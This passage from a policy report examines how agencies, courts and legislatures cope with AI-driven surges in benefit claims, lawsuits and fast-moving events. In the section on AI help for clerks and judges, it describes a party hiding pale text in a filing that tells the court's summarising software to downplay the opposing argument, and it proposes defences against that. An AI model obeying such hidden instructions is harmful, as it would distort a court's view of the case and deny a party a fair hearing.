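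Some cuts may come anyway, because the budget assumed that many people wouldn't apply. Legislators should then debate those cuts as a spending choice and vote on who loses out, rather than let officials quietly tighten the rules to reduce the queue.

### Paying people without a claim

The most ambitious redesign gets rid of the application, so people no longer have to make a case that an AI agent could write for them. Loosemore calls his version proactive confirmation. With a person's consent, the government uses the records it holds to work out what they are entitled to, makes an offer, and asks them to say if it is wrong. Estonia has done this for family benefits since 2019. When parents register a birth, the state tells them what they can receive and they confirm it. Austria has paid family allowance automatically after most births since 2015.

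Births suit this method because the state registers them and the rules are simple. Disability is much harder, since no database records how far someone can walk on a bad day. The method will miss anyone absent from official records, such as a homeless person or someone in informal work, and people who get no offer may wrongly conclude that they aren't entitled, so the ordinary application route has to stay open. An offer can also be too low, and many people will accept it because it came from the government.

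Robodebt, too, compared official records with what people had reported, but its wrong bills made people prove that they didn't owe money. When an offer of payment is wrong, a person gets less than they should, but they can refuse it. Automatic payment is safer if officials use the records to make offers and still require a person to check the records before recovering money.

Loosemore acknowledges that computers require exact rules, so officials lose the discretion to consider someone's particular circumstances. He also expects governments to restrict appeals severely, by charging fees or requiring a lawyer, because people will use AI to appeal every refusal. That would make wrong decisions harder to correct, but it doesn't seem inevitable. An agency could offer every refused person a quick internal check and keep longer hearings for disputes about facts. Loosemore's firm advises governments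 on redesigning services, so there is reason to look carefully at his claim that only redesign will be enough.

Agencies can make smaller changes much sooner. A form with a few specific questions and a word limit for each would stop most long letters. It needs a box for circumstances the questions don't cover, and staff must read what people write there. The Burnes Center for Social Change's *AI agents are coming for government* describes how Boston's chief information officer is experimenting with a way for AI agents to reach city services. That would give well-behaved agents a proper channel, though hostile ones would not have to use it.

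Agencies can also reduce the reasons people have to write. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people request public records and everyone can read the answers. Published answers reduce duplicate requests, so mySociety can make requests easier and still save officials work. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests treating complaints the same way, by looking for a fault that affects many people and correcting it once. The Housing Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about landlords in England, reports that more residents are complaining and also that more landlords are resolving the problem properly before it reaches the ombudsman. Reducing demand this way excludes nobody, but it is slow to start and can't help with requests that each depend on one person's circumstances.

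### Using AI to decide faster

Agencies have most often responded by adopting AI themselves, nearly always for just one step. Brazilian officials use it to check disability claims for forged medical certificates, and British planners use it to analyse public comments.

Suppose the invented agency's caseworkers spend 30% of their time reading and summarising letters, and software halves that time. They could then decide about 1,070 cases a week, up from 909. The backlog would still grow by roughly 1,200 cases in a year, instead of 9,500. If staff had to check every summary against the original letter, most of the saving would disappear.

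Broader use of AI would save agencies more time but bring greater risks, including biased decisions that nobody can explain and dependence on one supplier. A surge in claims is a bad time to decide how far to go, because managers with a ten-week queue will be tempted to skip the trials that would show whether the software refuses valid claims.

### Will governments choose barriers first?

Schmitz and colleagues predict that suppressing demand will become the default, because it is the only response available quickly enough once a surge has begun. So far, however, governments have introduced AI tools more often than barriers, in 21 cases compared with 14. They turned to redesign in 13 cases, but none of those changes was large.

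But the prediction is about acute surges, and most of the cases so far are moderate. A government under little pressure has time to try out software. A proper test would record what each of the worst-hit services did first and when, which the published totals don't show. The totals may also undercount barriers, because ministers are more likely to announce a new AI tool than a less convenient phone line. Loosemore, who has talked to dozens of public servants about the problem, says most are adding staff or barriers and know that neither will be enough. The evidence makes the prediction plausible but doesn't confirm it.

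It is unclear how well these responses work. Schmitz and colleagues write that measures such as fees and batch dismissal of comments appear effective, but they did not measure results. They base their confidence that governments can contain flooding mostly on earlier surges, when people still had to write the submissions themselves. The countries they studied also report publicly on how their services work, so the findings may not apply to poorer states with few digital records. Such a state might be harder to flood with online requests, but also less able to recover.

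### Checking exposed services now

Agencies have reason to act early because good responses take longer than bad ones. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments audit their services for exposure to floods of AI-driven requests, starting with a matrix of 13 factors. Some factors affect how likely a flood is, such as how capable and affordable agents are, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort a request takes, and how much it pays. Others affect how much damage a flood would do, including spare staff, the work the law requires for each request, and whether the budget assumes that few people will claim.

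Nobody has tested whether the matrix predicts anything, and the researchers did not place their own 84 cases in it, so a precise score would be misleading. Their simpler observation is more useful for a first pass because officials can apply it without forecasting AI progress. They can ask whether a request is worth money to the person making it and whether difficulty is the main thing limiting demand. A disability benefit with a 40-page form would be near the top of the list. Renewing a parking permit would be near the bottom, since the form is short and each driver needs only one permit. Public records requests bring the requester no money, but they belong on the list because the law requires an answer to each one.

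Besides counting requests, an audit should collect numbers that many agencies don't track, most importantly the average time staff spend on each case and the share of decisions the agency loses on appeal. An agency that counts only requests would notice the 15% rise in the example but miss the 10%. It also couldn't tell whether longer letters contained better evidence or just more words.

The audit could become one more reassuring document. To prevent that, each exposed service needs a plan with a budget and a workload level at which the plan takes effect. As with stress tests, the details most useful to an attacker could stay private.

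The researchers also want lawyers to establish now which responses are legal. Officials should find out before a backlog builds up whether a word limit on forms needs new regulations, and whether two departments can lawfully share the records needed for automatic payment. The review could also settle terms for any barrier an agency adopts in a hurry. Any such barrier should limit the length of requests before it limits the number of people who can make them, leave a free route for anyone without money or digital identity, and expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Before renewing it, legislators would have to look at who stopped applying and whether those people had good claims.

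## How can courts keep deciding cases as filings rise and evidence is easier to fake?

Courts have fewer ways to handle a backlog than agencies, which can hire caseworkers or simplify forms. Overloaded agencies also make more mistakes for courts to correct. Only Congress can add judgeships to the US federal courts, and the president and Senate must then agree on a judge for each one. Congress last passed a comprehensive expansion of trial judgeships in 1990. In 2024 it passed a bill to add 66 over about a decade, but President Biden vetoed it.

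A court cannot turn away a properly filed case because it is busy. A judge can dismiss a hopeless claim early, but somebody has to read it first, and US judges must interpret filings by people without lawyers generously and overlook technical defects. Because judges are independent, ministers cannot order them to work faster. Retired and part-time judges can take on some of the extra cases, but each court would get less help from them if filings rose nationwide.

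### More Americans are suing without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since the 2005 financial year, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved people representing themselves, but in the 2025 financial year the share reached 16.8%. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and was 41,490 in 2025. Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

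The increase in self-represented cases was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work of suing is writing a clear account of what happened. There was little increase in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Each case also creates more work. Court staff log every motion, response, order and hearing as an entry on the case's docket. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's first 180 days and found that self-represented cases averaged 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, up 38% from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because the number of these cases nearly doubled, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Average entries rose in cases with lawyers on both sides too, from 18.2 to 22.5, probably because lawyers use AI as well.

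The rise in filings has not slowed the courts so far. The share of cases finished within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic, both for cases with lawyers and for cases without them. Judges and clerks may be working longer hours or giving each filing less attention, but court records don't show which.

To check whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose every year, reaching 18% of complaints from early 2026.

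Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* independently found a similar result in 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. Their share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about three points a year after it. There was no clear jump at the release, which is consistent with people taking up the tools gradually.

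Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints cited more cases and came more often from first-time filers, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. According to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he thinks more weak claims reach court because AI spares people the work of drafting and lets them bypass lawyers who would advise against filing. That is plausible, but people with weak cases may also be more likely to use AI, perhaps after several lawyers have refused them.

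### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignore other causes of the rise in filings. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households took on more debt. People who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford lawyers, and the types of cases that grew most are ones poorer people tend to have. In 2025, federal agencies also dropped many of the enforcement cases that might have spared people from having to sue on their own.

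Shah and Levy had already acknowledged that their evidence is descriptive and that they don't claim to identify a causal effect. But they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, and Georgetown Law is right to object to that.

The other explanations don't seem large enough to account for the whole increase, though. According to Georgetown Law, self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports American state courts, gave Law360 a much smaller figure of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Even the larger increase is smaller than the 52% rise between 2023 and 2025, which took only two years. The retreat of federal enforcement may have added to the 2025 jump, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the year that ended in September 2024.

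Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors because they can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and researchers had not benchmarked them on legal text. The second concern is reasonably answered by the single false alarm among 800 older complaints, since those were legal documents too. A detector can still miss AI text that someone has reworded, so 18% may be too low. Georgetown Law treats all the sampled complaints as self-represented, but the sample also included lawyers' work and had too few self-represented complaints to show what share of self-represented people use AI.

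Critics point to the outcomes in Shah and Levy's data, where self-represented parties lost 13% of quickly resolved cases after ChatGPT's release, down from 19%, and settled 23%, up from 20%. But dismissals by judges also rose, from 60% to 63%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. The extra cases look about as strong as the earlier ones, most of which failed.

Debt and AI could both be contributing to the rise in filings, because debt gives people a reason to be in court and a chatbot helps them get there without a lawyer. Courts need to know how much each contributes, because a page limit won't prevent filings caused by a recession. These figures cover only federal courts. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, usually with lower fees and simpler rules, so Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there, but they have not yet measured it.

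### Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits. People can sue without a lawyer and rarely pay any costs, which makes it easy to flood these courts with cases.

According to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the seven social courts in the German state of Hesse received 20,330 new cases in 2025, almost 20% more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, they received 46% more than a year earlier, and requests for an urgent interim order made up 23% of new cases, up from an average of 15% in 2025. The number of judges' posts stayed at 82. The report also describes much longer AI-written submissions that often miss the point of the claimant's own case. One petition at the social court in Potsdam ran to 800 pages, according to Haberler's *Almanya'da mahkemeleri yapay zeka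 dilekçeleri boğdu! Hakime 800 sayfalık dava geldi* (2026).

Longer-term figures are less alarming. Hesse's social courts received more cases in every year from 2016 to 2020 than in 2025, including 27,879 in 2018. They finished 8% more cases in 2025 than the year before. Urgent cases took an average of 1.2 months, down from 1.5, but giving them priority lengthened ordinary suits from 20 months to 20.7. In Duisburg, the average case shortened from 14.8 months to 13.65, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). But if filings in Hesse stayed at the level of early 2026 and judges worked at their 2025 pace, the backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year, or 18%.

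German judges widely blame AI for the increase, but nobody counts AI-written submissions, according to *Sozialgerichte* (2026), Walsroder Zeitung's account of a survey of several courts. The Hesse report cites the rising cost of living and welfare reforms as causes. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from welfare and lawyers' groups showing that courts received 125% more urgent cases against job centres, the offices that pay unemployment benefits, in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. These groups think the job centres have become harsher. They campaign for claimants, but they have a good argument. About a third of the suits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the job centre's decision, so the caseload is partly a result of bad decisions by job centres.

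### What the pandemic taught courts

Court backlogs can outlast the disruptions that worsen them. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had about 38,000 cases waiting at the end of 2019. After COVID-19 halted jury trials, the number reached about 60,000 by mid-2021. The government opened temporary "Nightingale" courtrooms, but a barristers' strike, a shortage of criminal lawyers and limits on how many days courts could sit held up recovery. By mid-2025 the backlog was over 78,000. The temporary closure had contributed to pressure to limit jury trial, a long-standing legal protection, and in 2025 an official review proposed trying many more cases without a jury.

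The pandemic also forced courts to try remote hearings, and Texas courts held about 1.1 million between March 2020 and February 2021. The National Center for State Courts studied eight Texas counties and found that remote hearings took about a third longer than in-person ones because of technical trouble and unprepared participants. But judges reported that more people attended, since they didn't need a day off work. Remote hearings therefore improve access but do little for a court whose main shortage is judges.

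Holding hearings by video can change their results. Cook County, Illinois, moved most of its bail hearings for serious crimes to closed-circuit television in 1999, and researchers later found that average bail for the affected offences rose by about half. Video is safer for short scheduling hearings than for hearings where a judge has to assess a defendant.

### Reducing the work for each judge

Courts can use **early screening** to filter out weak claims. When an American plaintiff gets a fee waiver, a federal judge can dismiss a frivolous case before the defendant has to answer it. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who are easier to appoint than full federal judges, or to a new lower court that uses AI for most of its triage. But AI makes weak complaints look professional and gives some good ones a padded, generic style. Screeners need to look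 at the facts and the relief requested, because rejecting a claim for sounding like a chatbot would punish people for getting help.

Standard forms can help courts handle more filings. The federal courts already publish templates for many common claims, and before 2022 about 63% of cases in the types Shah and Levy call simple fell into categories with a matching form. A form that asks for the date, the decision and the harm lets a clerk find them quickly. Some people struggle to describe their problem on a form, and the judges' association NRV (2026) proposes that German social courts offer assisted online filing for those who need help. It also points out that judges must examine AI-written arguments as carefully as any others, so improving the form saves more work than complaining about bad drafting later.

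**Page limits** reduce the time judges spend reading. At two minutes a page, a 300-page complaint takes ten hours to read and a 20-page one takes 40 minutes. Limits should apply to argument and leave room for medical records and letters, and courts should be able to permit longer filings for a stated reason. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, has told one litigant that nobody can "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". Extreme cases need individual measures. Berlin's administrative court took such a measure in November 2026 after one man had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's secure mailbox, as beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports.

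German ministers are now discussing fees as a remedy. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports that Hesse's justice minister has proposed charging 15 euros for urgent applications, which the welfare association VdK opposes, and that Saxony's is considering a fee for suits. taz reported that the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications in November 2026, and that a "protective fee" is one possibility.

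A filing fee of €15 is nearly 3% of a single adult's monthly basic benefit, and the person applying may have just lost all of it. American experience also suggests that fees do little to deter filings once drafting is free. A federal case costs $405 to file, about twice the median state fee, yet the number of self-represented cases still nearly doubled. Waivers protect poor litigants, but courts have to check each request, and a chatbot can write those too. A charge at the end of the case would be fairer. German social courts can already make people pay costs if they persist after a judge has explained that their case is an abuse of the process. Using that power more widely would spare people with reasonable claims, although judges would have to spend time on each order.

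**Online dispute resolution** tries to settle cases before anyone has to judge them. In British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal handles most small claims up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. People answer questions on its website, which explains the law. The parties then negotiate, a case manager helps them, and a tribunal member decides whatever is left. The provincial cabinet appoints members for fixed terms, so it can add them faster than it could add judges. But officials who depend on the government for reappointment are less independent, so such a tribunal suits disputes between neighbours better than claims against the state. People also file more claims when the website is easy to use. German justice ministers favour testing online procedures anyway. Justizministerkonferenz's *Experimentierklauseln in den Prozessordnungen der Fachgerichtsbarkeiten* (2026) welcomes the legal clauses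 that let civil courts test an online procedure and supports similar ones for specialised courts, including the social courts.

**More judges** would help with every kind of case without keeping anyone out of court. To keep up with filings at the early 2026 rate, Hesse's social courts would need about 24% more judges, or some 20 people, assuming that cases take no longer than before. That seems affordable for a state of over six million people. Adding judges is harder in the United States because both parties want to know which president will choose them. Congress could get around this by approving posts that start after the next presidential election while the winner is still unknown.

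### Invented cases

Generative AI can produce realistic citations to cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A public database of AI errors in court filings has since grown to 1,353 cases, 804 of them from self-represented people, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and reported, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

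Some fabricated material has ended up in orders signed by judges. A Georgia trial judge signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on cases that didn't exist. An appeals court threw it out in June 2025. Later that year two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the Senate that their staff had used AI to prepare faulty rulings. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity. Both drafts went out before the usual checks, and the judges withdrew them after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

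Ordinary software can reliably check that a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database when someone files the document. Courts could return a filing to its sender within minutes if a cited case is missing from the database. Judging whether a real case supports the argument still takes a trained reader.

### Faked evidence

A fake recording can be harder to expose than a fake citation, because anyone can look up a citation in public records, but there may be no original to compare the recording with. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, self-represented plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. The judge noticed odd, repeating facial movements that a better fake would not have had. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025.

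American courts set a low bar for admitting evidence. The party offering a recording has to produce enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice is usually sufficient. The jury then decides whether the recording is genuine. That worked when convincing recordings were difficult to forge. An equally serious problem is that someone caught on a genuine recording can now claim that AI made it. In a 2023 case, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument.

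The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has treated these two questions as separate from whether to trust evidence that everyone agrees is AI output, such as a software reconstruction of a car crash.

| Rule | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US Federal Rule 707 | AI output offered without an expert must pass the reliability test for expert testimony | Public comment ended in February 2026; it can't take effect before December 2027 |
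| Draft US Federal Rule 901(c), on deepfakes | Someone who alleges a fake must first give evidence of it; the other side must then show that the item is probably genuine | Committee chose in 2025 to hold it in reserve |
| Louisiana's Act 250 | Lawyers must make reasonable efforts to check that their evidence is authentic | In force since August 2025 |
| New South Wales practice note | Nobody may use generative AI to write the content of affidavits or witness statements | In force since February 2025 |

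Draft Rule 901(c) deals sensibly with both fake evidence and false claims that evidence is fake. A party could not delay a trial merely by alleging a deepfake, but real grounds for suspicion would raise the standard for proving the evidence authentic. The committee held back because courts had seen few deepfakes and judges were managing with the existing rules. Since a federal rule takes around three years to pass, waiting until there are many cases would mean several years of trials without it. The committee could publish the draft now and withdraw it later.

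Louisiana's law binds only lawyers, so it would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had none. Courts could close this gap by asking every party who submits a recording for the original file and an account of who recorded it, when, and on what device. Honest people sometimes have only a copy that a friend forwarded, so failure to produce the original should count against a recording without automatically excluding it. Forensic experts cost more than most small claims are worth, so courts that want poor litigants to be able to challenge fakes will have to pay for some of the testing.

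### AI help for clerks and judges

Judicial guidance on AI seems to be looser than Shah and Levy describe. They write that it forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI, but Robert Conrad, who directs the federal courts' administrative office, told the Senate in October 2025 that the interim policy allows judges to use and test AI, cautions them against delegating the decision itself, and recommends that they verify everything the AI produces. Levy told 404 Media that judges should be able to use AI for routine, templated work while humans still do the judging.

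German courts are moving the same way. The Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), a resolution of the state justice ministers, recommends using AI to organize long files and set the parties' arguments side by side, especially in mass litigation. Frankfurt's local court has tested a tool called Frauke for claims over delayed flights. The judge decides the outcome, and the software assembles a draft from passages in the court's earlier rulings. This is a modest use of AI, and mistakes are easier to find because the judge already knows what the draft should say.

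Summaries are riskier because the judge may never see what the software left out. A party could also hide instructions in a document, in text too pale for a person to notice, that tell the court's software to play down the other side's argument. Courts can reduce these risks by converting filings to plain text, showing each party the summary of its own submissions, and letting it object within a few days. These checks use up some of the time that summaries save, but they preserve each party's right to be heard.

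### Would people accept an AI's judgment?

Courts depend on losing parties to comply, so their reaction matters as much as the quality of the ruling. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about 6,000 Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings before human and AI judges. People rated the human judges as fairer, but much of the gap closed when the AI gave a hearing and an explanation they could follow. An AI that did both could score about as well as a human judge who did neither. In other experiments, Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted human judges more and were more willing to bring a case before one, particularly when the dispute was emotionally difficult.

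Nobody in these experiments had lost a home or a benefit. The experiments also took place before most people had much experience with capable chatbots, and acceptance could have risen or fallen since. They tested decisions made entirely by AI, but courts are more likely to have a judge sign an AI draft after a short look. A losing party who finds out about that afterwards may feel cheated even if the ruling is correct, so courts should disclose it beforehand.

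Courts could test AI decisions on real disputes where both sides consent. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews each award. A public court could do something similar for small claims and guarantee the loser a fresh decision by a judge on request. Suppose a court sent AI 1,000 claims that would each have taken a judge two hours. If half the losers asked for a judge, the court would save 1,000 hours. If nine in ten asked, because chatbots wrote their requests, it would save only 200, and most parties would have waited longer for a judge's decision than if they had gone straight to one.

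## How can legislatures keep making law when events outrun them?

Many remedies for overloaded agencies and courts, such as new judgeships or simpler benefits, require legislation. A legislature can fail to pass it because its members can't meet or because they can't keep up with events. Continuity planners have worked mostly on the first problem. A cyberattack that closed airports and took down phone networks could cause it, but rapid AI-driven change is much more likely to cause the second.

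### Replacing members and keeping a quorum

A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a legislature's votes to count, which is a majority in each house of the US Congress. In most states the governor can fill an empty Senate seat at once, but a House seat stays empty until a special election, which takes about four months on average.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two think tanks sponsored the Continuity of Government Commission. Its report, *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003), opens with an imagined attack on Washington half an hour before a new president takes the oath. The commission wanted a constitutional amendment to let temporary members replace those killed. The House rejected such an amendment in 2004 by 353 votes to 63, according to Rogers's 2022 evidence to a House committee. Opponents did not want anyone to sit in the House without winning an election.

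Congress chose weaker measures in 2005. A law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats fall vacant, and a House rule allows a smaller quorum after a catastrophe. If 250 of the 435 members were alive but in hospital, the other 185 could not reach the usual quorum of 218. Under the rule, 93 of them would be enough after several days of failed attempts to assemble a majority. Shalala (2022), in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, told the House that the commission she co-chairs considers this rule unconstitutional and unwise.

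The commission now proposes that each member name possible successors in advance, and that if the member dies, one of them serve until voters choose a replacement. It dropped the idea of requiring a minimum number of deaths first, because nobody might know the number for days after an attack. If dead and incapacitated members together made up a majority, substitutes would also stand in for the incapacitated, who could return as soon as they declared themselves able. A separate amendment would let Congress meet remotely in a disaster if at least half of each house took part and every member had notice and access.

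Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington State, argued that successor lists would also remove a motive for assassination, because a killing would no longer change which party controls the House (Roll Call, 2024). Under the latest version, from July 2026, each member would list at least five people, and the governor would pick one within ten days (PolicySoup, *H.J. Res. 199 (119th) Bill Overview*, 2026). The proposal is still in committee, and its prospects look poor. The Senate passed three similar amendments in the 1950s and 1960s, but none became law.

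### Voting by proxy

When COVID-19 arrived, the House improvised a system of proxy voting. From May 2020, members could sign a letter authorising a colleague to cast their votes according to exact instructions. This allowed seriously ill members and new parents to keep voting. According to Brookings' *Proxy voting turns one* (2021), absences from uncontroversial votes fell by 58% among Democrats, who embraced the system, and rose by 79% among Republicans, who at first mostly refused it.

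Remote voting kept growing after the worst of the pandemic. Members cast 17,263 remote votes in 2021 and 23,154 by mid-September 2022, according to Daily Beast figures that jpitney (2023) quotes. Maryland Matters' *Remote Voting in the U.S. House Hits a Second Anniversary* (2022) reported that some members voted this way while campaigning for higher office. Each authorisation lasted only 45 days, but the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, decided whether to extend it and kept doing so until Republicans took control in January 2023 and ended the practice. A short expiry date is a weak check if the person who renews the power also benefits from it, as Pelosi did because she could schedule votes with less concern about who was in Washington.

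Proxy voting later led to a legal challenge. In December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending act, and 226 of the 427 members who voted did so by proxy. Texas sued to block one part of the act, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnancy. It argued that the House had no quorum. In August 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled against the state in an opinion by Graves (2025), but the full court reheard the case. On 20 November 2026 Wilson (2026), in *Texas v. Blanche*, wrote for nine of the court's 17 judges that members must be physically present to count towards a quorum, and that the House had therefore passed the act unconstitutionally.

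The order protects only Texas, and only from that one part of the act. But the reasoning applies to the whole act, and other litigants in those three states can now use it against any law that passed the same way. The Supreme Court could still reverse the decision. In January 2022 it declined to hear an earlier challenge from the Republican leader Kevin McCarthy, according to The Daily Beast's *How Lawmakers Are ‘Quiet Quitting’ Congress* (2022).

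By the four-part test, proxy voting let Congress decide in time but left the legality of its decisions in doubt for almost four years. The ruling also makes the 2005 quorum rule look riskier, since Wilson wrote that Congress cannot get around the quorum requirement through its own rules. If a few dozen survivors passed laws after an attack, those would be the laws the country most needed to keep. A constitutional amendment would settle the question, but so far Congress has shown no interest in passing one in calm times.

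### Britain's hybrid Parliament

The British Parliament had less legal trouble meeting remotely, because each house controls its own procedure and courts don't review it. Planners had not considered social distancing, but the House of Lords moved online in April 2020 and began hybrid sittings in June, with some members in the chamber and others on screen.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and Parliament* (2021) found that the number of contributions rose, and that members with disabilities, caring duties or long journeys found it easier to take part. Committees worked well by video, but debates did not, because members had to sign up in advance, could not interrupt a minister, and sometimes had only a minute or two to speak. Members also lost the private conversations in which they used to test an argument or find allies.

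The House of Commons abandoned online voting after a few weeks and relied on proxies. A majority of members gave theirs to a whip, the party manager responsible for getting them to vote with the party. Remote voting can weaken or strengthen party discipline. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the Commons, complained that voting from home made it harder for whips to persuade doubters in person, according to PoliticsHome (2024). But a whip who holds members' proxies has less need to persuade them, since a rebel must first withdraw the proxy. The US House had limited each member to holding ten proxies, a sensible precaution.

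Ministers gained most from the disruption. Of 424 pandemic regulations, 397 became law before Parliament examined them. The relevant acts already allowed this, so hybrid sittings were not the cause, but they did leave members less able to object.

Committees are the obvious place to keep remote participation. The Modernisation Committee's *Virtual participation by Members in select committee meetings* (2026) recommended a pilot in the Commons lasting until the end of this Parliament. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), members could join by video in two defined circumstances and would need medical evidence if they did so for health reasons. The pilot would keep the equipment and habits in use, so staff wouldn't have to start again in the next emergency.

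### Ukraine's parliament at war

During the pandemic, Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, authorised committees to meet by video and gave staff remote access to its document system. So when Russia invaded in February 2022, members already had a lawful way to do most of their work away from the building, and came in only to vote.

Ukraine's parliament kept making law after Russia's 2022 invasion by voting very quickly. PARLIAMENT Journal's *Military Parliamentarism* (2024) found that between 24 February and 2 April, with Russian troops near Kyiv, members passed 70 laws and three resolutions in 57 minutes of consideration, an average of 47 seconds each. The speaker read out a title and number and called the vote. Members often received the agenda half an hour to an hour beforehand, and some may not have known what they were voting on. Sessions were not broadcast live, so opposition members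 could not appeal to the public, and ministers stopped answering questions in open session.

Some improvisations improved parliament's work. When party leaders met without cameras, they stopped making speeches and agreed on realistic agendas. Bills were skipping the usual legal check, so the parliament's lawyers sent their comments to committees earlier. But parliament broke its own procedural rules in passing two-thirds of laws, and this share hardly changed as the physical danger receded. The journal's researchers want these laws audited in case any is unconstitutional, and they think the lack of debate was no longer justified by early 2023.

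Restrictions outlasted the emergencies that justified them. In June 2023, two days before the pandemic officially ended, members of Ukraine's parliament extended the rule that let committees meet off air, this time citing martial law. Regular broadcasts of full sittings resumed only in September 2025, according to *Ukraine resumes live broadcasts of parliament sessions after over 3-year break*.

By then Ukraine's parliament had the opposite problem. In its session from autumn 2025 to early 2026 it passed 63 laws, the fewest of any session in its term, according to the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Monitoring Report of the Activity of the Verkhovna Rada* (2026). Bills that went through two readings took an average of 382 days, and members submitted about half as many formal questions as in the previous session. The agency warns that these numbers measure activity, not quality, and that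 air raids disrupted parliament's work that winter.

Majorities became harder to find in Ukraine's parliament as its membership fell. A law needs 226 votes, a majority of the 450 seats set by the constitution, however many are filled. With 393 members left, that is 57.5% of them. Some seats have been empty since Russia first seized territory in 2014, and Ukraine cannot hold elections under martial law. American rules lower the quorum when members are missing, which risks a tiny and unrepresentative legislature. Ukraine's fixed threshold avoids that risk but can cause deadlock.

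Jarábik (2026), in *The Rada Reawakens*, attributes the slowdown in Ukraine's parliament more to politics than to procedure: a corruption scandal had removed the official who had kept the president's party in line, many of its members saw little chance of re-election, and over a hundred members of parliament were under investigation. Even so, opposition votes helped pass measures in April 2026 that unlocked at least €2 billion of European funding. Ukraine's experience suggests that unity can carry a legislature through the first months of an emergency, and that the legislature should restore debate and questioning before that unity runs out. But Ukraine was at war with a visible enemy, and a slow economic upheaval probably wouldn't produce the same early consensus.

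### Why law falls behind technology

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law and regulation. It arises partly because the people writing a rule can't know how others will use the technology. But legislators can also fall behind on problems they understand. A US law of 1986 let police obtain emails more than 180 days old from a service provider without a warrant, because storage was expensive and Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a server that long had abandoned it. Thirty years later, when people routinely kept old emails, the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant. The Senate never voted on the bill.

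The main remedies work on different parts of the delay.

| Tool | Delay it shortens | Who decides when the time comes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house technical advice | Understanding the problem | Legislators | Reports arrive late, or nobody reads them |
| Standby laws | Passing a law | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic | The trigger fits the last crisis |
| Delegated powers with thresholds | Updating details | An agency | Legislators stop paying attention |
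| Scheduled reviews | Noticing that a law is out of date | Ministers, then legislators | The review changes nothing |
| Sunset clauses | Getting an old law back on the agenda | Legislators | A useful law lapses by accident |

### Advice that legislators can trust

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff and a board of members drawn equally from both parties and both houses. It wrote roughly 750 reports. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that. Critics complained that its reports often took more than a year, and a new Republican majority closed the office to save money.

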